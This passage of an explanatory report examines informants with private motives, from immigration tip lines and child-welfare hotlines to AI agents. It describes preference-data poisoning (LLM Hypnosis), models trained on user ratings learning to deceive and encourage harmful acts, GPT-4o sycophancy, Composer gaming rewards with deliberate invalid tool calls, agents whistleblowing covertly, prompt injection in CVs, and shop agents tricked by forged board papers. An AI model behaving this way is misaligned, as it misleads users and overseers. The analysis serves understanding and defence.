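The hotline took 1,940 calls in its first two weeks, most of them pranks. In 66 calls, staff found a suspect the caller mentioned in the department's database. In another 137, the caller reported someone who wasn't in it. That person might be an undocumented immigrant the authorities had never encountered, or might be in the country legally, so the logs, like the wartime records, can't be used to calculate an error rate. Splinter also chose its examples because they were petty, and it did not count how many callers had each motive.

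VOICE staff often referred callers to ICE's main tip line. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, reviewed descriptions of calls to that line in 2018 and found similar ones. A woman reported her estranged husband during a property dispute, although she had known his immigration status for years. A man reported his former girlfriend and said she had taken advantage of him. An ICE spokesman said that such calls could come in and that the agency set its priorities by the seriousness of the allegation.

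Many of these accusations may well be true, since people who have lived with someone usually know whether that person has a visa. The estranged wife kept quiet for years and appears to have reported her husband because of the property dispute. Verifying tips, as ICE promises to do, protects people against false reports but would not help this husband. If many informants behave as she did, former partners, landlords and rivals will choose whom ICE arrests, even if everyone arrested has broken immigration law.

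In its *Comment in Response to the DHS/ICE Notice of Revision* (2023), the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (ILRC), a non-profit that opposes anonymous tips, describes how US law addresses this problem in one area. When victims of domestic violence and some other crimes qualify for special protection, the government may not decide against them solely on information from the abuser or the abuser's household. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tells its staff to treat such information as "inherently suspect". The rule applies even if the information is accurate, so it reduces what an abuser can gain by informing. But staff can apply it only if they know who sent the tip, and the ILRC points out that they can't know this when the form is anonymous.

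### Accurate sorting of unreliable tips

The tip records show that some informants have private motives, but they are not evidence that ICE's model misreads tips, favours malicious ones or leads to more arrests of innocent people. The Florida form was a state project. The VOICE calls and those that VTDigger described came years before ICE used the model, which in any case handles only web tips.

Accurate sorting would not make the tips more reliable. Suppose that in a hypothetical batch of 1,000 tips, 20 describe real emergencies and another 50 come from people who want a rival investigated and so describe a minor matter as gang activity or trafficking. A model that never misread a tip would mark all 70 as urgent, because they all describe something serious. Only 29% of those 70 would be real emergencies. ICE was already ranking allegations by their seriousness in 2018, so informants had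 a reason to exaggerate before the model arrived.

A correct summary may still leave out a reason to doubt the tip. The Florida informant who wanted a wife deported wrote at length about her supposed affair. "Suspected immigration fraud" would be a fair summary, but an analyst who read only those words would not learn that the accusation came from an angry spouse. ICE's analysts can read the full tip, and a well-designed summary could mention the relationship. The inventory does not list signs of a personal dispute among the things the model looks for.

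DHS would need two tests to find out how well the system works. The first would compare the model's categories with those that experienced analysts choose after reading the full tips, to measure how well the model reads. The second would follow a random sample of tips, including some that the model ranked low, to see how many were true. A high score on the first test would not be evidence that the informants were honest.

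### A child-welfare tool that predicted the next call

ICE's model hasn't been trained on the agency's earlier tips, so malicious informants haven't shaped how it works. By contrast, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania trained a model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, on what happened after calls to its child-welfare hotline. The county's call screeners, who decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect, began using it in August 2016. *Developing predictive risk models to support child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) explains that the tool uses hundreds of pieces of data to estimate the risk to a child, and that screeners consider the estimate together with their own judgement.

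The first version predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home. It also predicted re-referral, meaning that someone would report the child again within two years of the screeners deciding not to investigate. The county had good reason to be interested in repeat calls, because no caseworker visits the family when screeners dismiss a report, and a new call may be one of the few signs that they made a mistake.

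Screeners saw only the highest score that any child in the family received on either model. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the older of two children scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scored 7 and 11. The screener saw a 15, but would have seen a 12 if the county had used only the removal model. A prediction about future phone calls could therefore raise a family's score even when the prediction about removal did not.

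The political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticised this use of repeat calls in her book *Automating Inequality*. According to a review of the book, her objection is that calls to the hotline seem to be racially biased and are sometimes malicious, and that nobody can screen out the malicious ones because the calls are anonymous. A model trained to predict calls predicts who is likely to be reported, which is not the same as who is likely to be harmed.

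Suppose screeners dismiss reports about 1,000 families, 100 of which have a hostile neighbour or former partner who keeps calling. Suppose also that serious abuse occurs in 5% of those 100 families and 5% of the other 900, and that within two years callers report 60% of the 100 families again but only 20% of the others. A model that predicted these calls perfectly would score the 100 families three times as high as the others on average, although their children were in no greater danger.

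The model can do this only if something in its data distinguishes the 100 families, since it has no record of who hates whom. A history of earlier reports is an obvious candidate. A neighbour who has called three times has added three reports to the family's file, and a fourth call would seem to confirm that a history of reports is a warning sign. The neighbour would then have supplied both the evidence the model uses and the outcome its developers use to judge it.

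Nobody has shown how much malicious calls affected the scores in Allegheny County. Eubanks described a different kind of distortion to NPR, saying that people report black and biracial families about three and a half times as often as white ones. That figure includes reports from mandated reporters, such as teachers and doctors, who must by law report suspected abuse. Most of them have no quarrel with the family, but their reports could still reflect prejudice or the effects of poverty, which, according to the review, are hard to distinguish from neglect. Eliminating malicious calls would not solve this problem.

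The county disputed parts of Eubanks's account. In February 2018, Eubanks (2018) replied to an official statement that called key aspects of an extract from the book inaccurate. From December 2018, when the county introduced a second version, the tool predicted only removal. The county explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that a high re-referral score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. The critics had argued something similar, but the county also credits an independent evaluation, so the criticism may not have caused the change.

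A hostile caller has less influence over removals than over calls, because anyone can make a second call, whereas officials have to look into a case before they take a child away. Even with the new target, though, the tool still depends partly on its informants, because officials can remove a child only if they learn about the family, often from a report. If callers watch some families more closely than others, officials will discover more of the real neglect in those families, and a model trained on removals will rate them as more dangerous. The model may also influence the outcome it predicts, because a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation makes removal possible.

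### Mass reporting on social platforms

Mass reporting is a coordinated attempt to get a post or an account removed by sending many complaints about it, sometimes thousands. Social platforms carry far more posts than their staff can read, so they ask users to report rule-breaking and rely on software to sort the reports and sometimes to act on them. If the software treats a larger number of complaints as stronger evidence, groups have good reason to send as many as they can.

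In December 2021, Meta, which owns Facebook, described such a network that had operated in Vietnam and targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members sent hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints about their targets. Many also ran fake accounts that posed as the targets, then reported the real accounts as fake. They manufactured the evidence for their own accusation, as the army's agents in Guatemala did when they painted guerrilla slogans on walls. Meta removed the network for trying to silence people this way. Meta's description shows how the method works, but not how often it succeeded.

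Software that counts a thousand coordinated complaints as a thousand independent observations has the same weakness as the three-source rule in Vietnam, on a much larger scale. Blocking fake accounts helps only partly. Meta said the people in the Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, so real users filed many of the complaints.

A platform can instead ignore the number of complaints and judge each on its merits, but attackers may still gain from sending more. Suppose software reviews a post afresh after every complaint, and each review has a 1% chance of wrongly removing an innocent post. If the errors are independent, a post that attracts 100 complaints has a 63% chance of being removed. The platform can avoid this by making one careful decision about the post and applying it to all later complaints that contain nothing new. Human reviewers can also restore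 accounts on appeal, but an activist who loses an account during a protest may get it back too late for it to be useful.

### AI agents that report wrongdoing

People start all the reports described so far, but AI agents could also start them. Companies increasingly give agents long tasks with access to files, messages and computer systems, and an agent may come across evidence of a crime. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay that argues for allowing AI systems to report misconduct within AI companies, gives an invented example in which an agent speeding up a training process finds that an outside account has access to unreleased models. The agent traces this access to the employee who gave it the task and discovers that the same person has switched off the security alerts. It then reports the evidence through an internal channel without telling the employee.

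One argument for this kind of reporting is that, as AI agents take over more of a company's research, employees may no longer see enough of the details to notice theft or a breach of safety rules. Employees who do notice can lose their jobs or reputations by speaking up. If an agent tells only the person it works for, that person may be the culprit or may accidentally warn the culprit. The essay also proposes that companies use the agents they already have instead of building special informers, because those agents will see the evidence during their ordinary tasks.

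The essay concedes that monitoring may already catch much of this misconduct. Companies can check the actions of AI systems far more thoroughly than they audit people, so agents' reports might add little. But the essay argues that reports from other agents would provide an independent line of defence if someone compromised the monitoring system or the team that runs it.

False alarms are a bigger problem because agents perform so many tasks. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents complete 100,000 tasks in a month, and 10 of these involve real misconduct. The agents report 9 of the 10, and they wrongly report one innocent task in 1,000. The company receives about 109 reports, and only 8% are correct. If the agents investigated before reporting and cut their false alarms to one in 50,000, about 82% would be correct. This is why the essay says agents should look for innocent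 explanations first. In another of its examples, an agent notices that someone has removed three safety tests. It finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests have replaced the old ones, so it reports nothing.

Investigation gives less protection when someone has planted the evidence. An employee who wants to ruin a colleague could forge messages or alter a log for an agent to find. The agent may search carefully and still find only what the employee prepared. A guilty person could prevent a report the same way, for instance by writing a false explanation for the missing safety tests. The essay acknowledges that people could fabricate evidence or use the reporting channels against colleagues, but it doesn't offer a specific defence.

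Planted evidence also hides who the real informant is. When a farmer accuses a neighbour, the soldiers at least know that the accusation comes from a villager who may have a grudge. An AI agent has no land or personal rivals, so reviewers may trust its report more, even though someone with a great deal to gain planted the evidence. Reviewers would therefore need to ask who could have created each document and who had access to it, as well as whether the agent interpreted it correctly.

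The essay recommends that an agent should sometimes conceal its suspicions from the user and record them in a private workspace that reviewers and monitoring systems can read. This stops a thief from destroying the evidence, but it also means that an innocent employee can't point out a forgery before the report goes in. The essay also notes that a badly behaved AI system could use a hidden workspace for its own scheming. A company could reduce the danger to innocent employees by letting agents report in secret but requiring reviewers to hear the accused before imposing any penalty.

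Some models already behave like whistleblowers without being asked. The essay quotes Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company found such behaviour only in test scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic called the behaviour unintended and advised customers against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might see what looks like evidence of grave wrongdoing. Someone could create such a setting at an innocent organisation by planting incriminating documents.

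In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic warns that many people try to make Claude misbehave by inventing false contexts or impersonating others. A forged file meant to provoke a report to the police would be one such false context. Partly for this reason, and partly because Claude often can't verify whom it is talking to or see the wider situation, Anthropic wants it to be unusually careful about high-stakes actions. Anthropic accepts that an AI system could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission once it has exhausted other options. But it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and for now it asks Claude to rule this out.

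That restriction still allows the internal channels the essay focuses on, since a company can authorise its agents to use them. A mistaken internal report does less damage than a mistaken call to the police, and internal reviewers can examine records that an outsider would never see. Internal channels fail when the people who run them are involved in the misconduct or sabotage the reports. The essay leaves open whether an agent should then contact an outside authority. It suggests that companies should act on agents' reports as little as possible until tests show how reliable those reports are.

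## What happens when AI models learn from users' ratings?

When an AI model learns from users' ratings, a few users can change what it tells everyone by voting strategically. The model can also learn to please the people who rate it instead of helping them, even if every user votes sincerely. Removing dishonest users would therefore solve only the first problem.

### Steering a model with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could change what a model treats as fact. One reason to doubt it was that chatbot users can't write the model's training examples and can only ask questions and vote on its answers. Another was that many researchers believed training on preferences changes a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge.

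The team trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on a mix of ordinary ratings from a public dataset and misleading ratings from an imagined user, who chose questions and votes to promote a particular falsehood or bad habit. They then gave the model questions with two possible answers, one of which the user had promoted. The table shows how often the model gave the promoted answer a higher probability.

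| What the user promoted | Misleading ratings | Ordinary ratings | Without misleading ratings | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The invented things included a jungle animal called a wag, and one of the false news stories was about a one-day fall of 9% in American share prices. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed around 60%, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed a problem.

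Using five times as many ordinary ratings reduced the success rate of the false news only from 85% to 73%, probably because the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects. Thousands of sincere votes on recipes and essays contain no evidence about share prices, so they don't contradict the one user who votes on that topic. Similarly, a patrol that talks to a hundred villagers has only one source on a family if the other ninety-nine never mention it.

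The model in this experiment was easier to attack than a commercial chatbot would be. Misleading votes made up 9% to 40% of the training data in these tests, a share that one person could hardly supply to a company with millions of ratings. Nobody screened the votes for suspicious patterns. Zephyr had already learned from the public dataset that supplied the ordinary ratings, so those ratings did little to counteract the misleading ones. Also, a model that picks a falsehood from two options may not state it unprompted in conversation. Even so, the study shows that votes can affect more than style. An extended version, also called *LLM Hypnosis* and written for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, found the same effects with a second training method, so they are not specific to the first.

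### Learning to please the rater

A user who rates a model's answer resembles the engineer in Tirole's example, who inspects a worker's parts and reports the faults to the employer. The developer can't judge millions of answers, so it relies on users' ratings, which the model can influence with pleasing answers. If flattering answers get higher ratings, training makes flattery more common, even if the model has no plan to bribe anyone.

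Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed early on that training a model on users' ratings can teach it to manipulate and deceive them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

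They built four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating, and the model learned to give the bad answer in all of them:

- People who felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence wanted approval, and the model began to encourage them.
- People who asked it to book a ticket couldn't see that the booking system had failed, and it told them that the booking had succeeded.
- People who were unsure whether to try something harmful heard less about the risks.
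- People with strong political opinions heard that they were right, however extreme the opinion.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic. For the conversations about temptation, the researchers therefore made only 2% of users vulnerable, with background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to give the other 98% sensible advice. Using the descriptions to tell the two groups apart gained it votes from the 2% without losing any from the rest, who would have disapproved of harmful encouragement. The pattern persisted when the descriptions differed in some way other than gullibility.

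Paid labellers are less exposed to this kind of targeting than users are. A model usually knows nothing about the labeller who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on labellers in general. Users tell a chatbot a lot about themselves before they rate its answers.

Such a model doesn't fit the usual picture of capture, because its answers serve only the user's wish to hear approval at the moment of rating. They don't serve the developer's goals or the lasting interests of a user whom the model encourages to take drugs.

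### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. The harmful behaviour declined little, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the model did better on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. Even before this remedy, the tests had often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the tests seldom include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

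The other remedy used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about failed bookings to the subtler tactic of discouraging people from travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter detected lies more easily than discouraging remarks, so these remarks stayed in the training data and continued to earn good ratings.

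The study shows what training does if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so, because the researchers wrote that tendency into the simulation. Testing this on real people in distress would have been unethical. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. Later evidence from real users concerns milder behaviour and comes mainly from companies that trained their products on clicks.

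### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and quickly withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Another change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

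OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

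The trial with users was weak corroboration because it drew on the same kind of source as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, and it included such clicks in its measures of the trial's success. If users tend to approve of flattery, flattery will raise the model's score in both the training and the trial. The expert testers were a more independent source because their job was to compare the model's behaviour with the company's written principles.

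OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a release even if its metrics looked good.

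Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has a stake in how the failure looks. Its admission that it overruled its own testers is more credible than its promises, because it makes the company look worse. But OpenAI didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the clicks caused.

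### What a heart measures

An experiment at Meta isolated the effect of users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts, an emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. The researchers first trained a program to predict whether an answer would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

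In tests of the three versions with real users, a small weight on hearts increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger weight by 28%. Both versions scored lower on safety and helpfulness than the one that ignored hearts, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

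The users had been honest, but many had used the heart to end a conversation warmly, so the program learned to associate hearts with endings. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that caused this, but the filter helped only marginally, and they relied on the separate safety score instead.

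They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in its second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people who already like a product may both praise it and return to it, so this doesn't show that training a chatbot to collect hearts will keep more users.

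Hearts were still useful for measurement. Across ten earlier versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the program's average score closely tracked the rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. The program also correctly predicted that the new versions would get more hearts. But training weakened the connection between a heart and a good answer. A developer can therefore learn more from a rating it only monitors than from one it trains the model to maximise.

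Hearts also come from a small and perhaps unusual group of users, and only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. In a 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users by Cooper and Zafiroglu, 63% were men and more than three quarters were under 35. The researchers recruited some of them on forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, so these figures may not describe everyone who gives feedback. Still, nothing ensures that people who give feedback are representative of all users.

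### What developers lose by ignoring users

Developers could avoid these problems by ignoring what users think of the answers, but they would lose information they can't easily get elsewhere. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much a user's comment helps a model correct an answer. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and planted errors in them, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. A model then tried to improve each faulty answer, alone or with a comment explaining how to fix the error.

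Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger of the two main models tested, fixed 86% of the errors without a comment and 96% with a full explanation. It fixed about 90% when the comment said only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gained more from this bare comment, improving from 49% to about 60%, and it reached 81% with the full explanation.

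The researchers repeated the test with users' comments from real conversations. The stronger model dealt with the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it, and the smaller model did so in 26% and 53%. These results are less convincing because a second model judged whether each new answer had addressed the user's comment, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that was given the comment. The second model's judgments also agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

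Developers often use AI judges to compare answers, and the most important finding is that one such judge often failed to choose the corrected answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which the stronger model had fixed the problem only after reading the comment, then had another strong model choose the better of the two revised answers. It chose the corrected answer in 55% of the cases with planted errors and in only 34% of those from real conversations. It often preferred changes in style to a correction it had failed to recognise.

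Earlier researchers had used an automatic judge of this kind and concluded that users' comments were too noisy to help much. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that flaws in the judge led to this conclusion. If they are right, a developer that uses one model to screen feedback for another risks discarding the comments it most needs, those about errors that neither model can detect.

This argument supports listening to users, but not trusting all of them. The comments on the planted errors came from a model that knew what the error was, so they were always honest and correct. The study also measured how well a model revised a single answer. It didn't test what happened when developers trained on the comments, although the researchers expect the benefit to carry over. The researchers judged only 48% of the real complaints to be relevant to everyone who asked the same question. If someone asks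 for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the complaint is fair, but it isn't a reason to give a vegan recipe to most people who want pasta.

### Estimating which users pay attention

If only some users' ratings are valuable, a developer will want to know which users to rely on. It can't check them in the usual way, by slipping in questions with known answers, because users choose their own questions. *Users as Annotators* proposes another method for chatbots that sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. The developer takes the answers from two different models, one known to be stronger. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than careless users, who choose at random.

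The method describes each user by a number η (the Greek letter eta) for attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. If μ (mu) is the share of comparisons in which a careful judge would prefer the stronger model's answer, then:

P(user chooses the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Suppose μ, the probability that a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model, is 0.74. Over 50 comparisons, that user would choose the stronger model about 37 times. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would do so about 27 times, and one who clicked at random about 25 times. A statistical procedure estimates how attentiveness varies among all users, then uses each person's record to estimate their own level. These calculations don't require anyone to read the questions or the answers.

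The method could give careful users more weight, but in the main experiments it removed the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. The researchers simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, trained a model on their choices and measured how often its answers beat those of the original model. In four tests, removing these users raised the win rate from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%. Removing a larger share worked better when more users were careless, but removing too many left too little data.

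When the two models were equally good, the method did not help, because careful and careless users then choose each model equally often. The win rate stayed at 59%, although it would have reached 67% if the researchers had sorted users by their true attentiveness. A developer must therefore sometimes show users an answer it expects to be worse in order to learn which users to trust.

The simulated users were careless but never strategic. A shopkeeper who judges 48 comparisons honestly and lies in the two that mention the shop would still choose the stronger model about 36 times out of 50, so the method would treat the shopkeeper as attentive. Removing the shopkeeper's reason to lie would require a different rule for combining ratings. The method could also penalise sincere people with unusual tastes, since someone who likes the weaker model's plainer style might choose it half the time and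 look careless. The researchers suggest grouping similar users or taking the question's subject into account, which would help if people with the same tastes ask similar questions.

Carelessness may also do less damage than shared bias. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They had three trained annotators judge the same pairs of answers and used the results to train reward models, the programs that score answers. A reward model trained only on unanimous verdicts agreed with the annotators on 70.9% of unanimous test cases. One trained on a randomly chosen annotator's verdict for every pair did just as well, at 71.0%. Random disagreements tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a liking for flattery doesn't if most raters share it, and attentive users may have it too.

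### How developers use live feedback in 2026

Developers who published their methods in 2026 still use live feedback from users, but they differ in how directly they train on it. For Meta's AI characters, the main reward comes from trained annotators' judgements. Meta uses predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help choose among candidate answers, the best of which become training examples.

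Nie and colleagues explain why they don't reward the model directly for predicted thumbs-up reactions. Users often react at the end of a conversation, when the model's message is a thank-you or a good night, so this reward would favour pleasantries. Users also tend not to react to early clarifying questions and to reward the final answer, so it would favour long answers over useful questions.

Meta learned to distrust very high scores after one version of its chatbot characters failed. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated the new version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, people engaged with the new version 2.9% less than with the previous one. The team now treats a score above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a sign that the chatbot has learned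 to exploit the scoring. Seven of the eight versions released to the public did increase engagement. But Meta chose engagement as the goal, and people can spend more time with a chatbot without benefiting from it.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer directly on users' behaviour. It published the method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, a machine-learning tutorial site. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model and tests it for new faults. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with real users, the share of the model's edits that people kept in their code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

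Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less and less. Meta's thumbs-up data had discouraged clarifying questions, whereas Cursor's rewards encouraged too many, but in both cases the model was responding to when feedback arrived rather than to whether a question was useful.

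Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to hide from real users than from simulated ones, because people trying to get work done won't put up with them. This is more plausible for programming than for conversation. A programmer usually discovers whether the code runs and has to deal with the consequences of keeping a bad edit in a real project, so the signal is harder to fake than a click. A person who asks a chatbot for reassurance may never learn that the advice was bad. Even in programming, users of Composer currently respond within about an hour of an edit, which is too soon to reveal a security flaw that nobody notices for months.

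## What happens when AI systems rely on documents supplied by interested parties?

When an AI system relies on a document, whoever wrote it can influence the system's decision without changing the model. A misleading document only has to work on the model that reads it, whereas a misleading rating is one of thousands used in training. The system's best defence depends on whether the document contains instructions to the model or false claims.

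### Orders and false claims

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it has to read as one stream of text. An author can therefore put an instruction in a document, and the model may follow it as if it came from the operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that job applicants have tried it on automated screening systems by hiding instructions in their CVs.

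A model reviewing a scientific paper can disregard the sentence "Recommend this paper for acceptance", and any other order in the text, without knowing whether the paper is any good, because authors have no authority over their reviewers. It can't do the same with claims such as "Our method halves the error rate", because true results look just like false ones and ignoring every claim would leave it nothing to review. Similarly, a patrol can ignore a farmer who orders it to arrest a neighbour, but it has to weigh the farmer's claim that the neighbour feeds the rebels.

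Refusing orders found in documents is hard because some are legitimate, as when a user asks an assistant to follow an installation guide. The system has to know whose instructions to follow, and an informant can lie about that too. If someone forges a letter from the owner of a business, the system must first judge the factual claim that the owner wrote it.

### A shop run by a language model

In 2025 Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had a version of the language model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked with customers on Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who gained from every concession it made and enjoyed trying to trick it.

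Anthropic reports that customers talked Claudius, an AI system running a shop, into handing out discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

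Most of these customers could get a discount from the model by asking, without deceiving it. A shopkeeper can refuse such a request without investigating anything, because it is neither an order nor a factual claim. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in because its training as a helpful assistant had made it too eager to agree.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same eagerness in all the models that ran its seven vending machines, which had more than 500 users at AI companies and similar firms. When one agent offered $50 of store credit for $1, a customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent called the sale of $50,000 of credit for $1,000 an "incredible business investment" and let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Customers also supplied the agent's measure of success, as well as its orders. A different customer had asked it to put scores for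 trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs thought it gave more weight to those scores than to profit.

The agent could have avoided this loss by comparing the price with the value of the credit, which takes almost no effort. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own count, the orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought in $40. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, it contacted Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders. The company found that such reminders of the profit goal helped, but they had to come from its own staff or from customers willing to argue against a bargain.

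### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, check prices and delivery times in a web browser, and send payment links to collect money before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research the price and delivery time of each newly requested product before quoting them. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes became more realistic, and the shop now rarely had a week in which it lost money.

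Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among its most effective changes. But it didn't test each change separately, and it notes that the customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. The improvement therefore doesn't show how the shop would fare against new customers who hadn't tired of asking and had more to gain.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite its manager. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so Cash's approval added little independent corroboration.

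### False votes and forged board papers

Even with better records, Claudius still accepted false claims about matters the records did not cover. During a vote on a name for the new manager, one employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius believed this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

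Claudius could have checked the claim by asking each employee to vote individually. Anthropic had given it a tool for creating online forms and reading the answers, so the vote would have taken only a few minutes of its customers' time.

Wilkins's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* describes a trial at the Wall Street Journal in which Claudius started with $1,000 and at first refused outrageous requests, such as one for a PlayStation 5. It became less resistant after about 70 journalists got access to it. The reporter Katherine Long persuaded it, over about 140 messages, to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment. Another employee then convinced it that charging for goods broke the newspaper's rules, and it cut prices to zero again.

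Cash ended the free offer. Long responded with forged documents in which the company's board suspended Cash's powers and halted all profit-making sales. Cash resisted at first, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. The experiment ended after three weeks with the shop about $1,000 in debt.

The forgery succeeded, and the agents could not have detected it by rereading the document. A real board could legitimately have issued such an order, so a rule against obeying strangers would not have been enough. The agents needed to ask someone whose identity they already knew, through a channel that the reporter did not control. One message to a manager would probably have exposed both the invented rule and the forged papers.

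Such checks take up other people's time. Andon Labs reports that people tried to trick its agents several times a day at most locations, so a manager who had to confirm every story would soon be doing the agent's job. It would take less time to check only claims that would change who is in charge or affect every price. The operator could also set a minimum price in the checkout software that no conversation can change. At the Journal, Claudius had an $80 limit on the orders it could place without approval, but evidently no limit on what it could give away. A fixed minimum would block some reasonable exceptions, which a person would then have to approve.

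AI shopkeepers have improved since then. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) in June that AI could already run a vending machine business and might run something like Walmart within two years. His company builds these shops, so he has a stake in the forecast. He also acknowledged that an agent gets overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things at once, which is when checking their claims would be hardest.

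### Hidden instructions in academic papers

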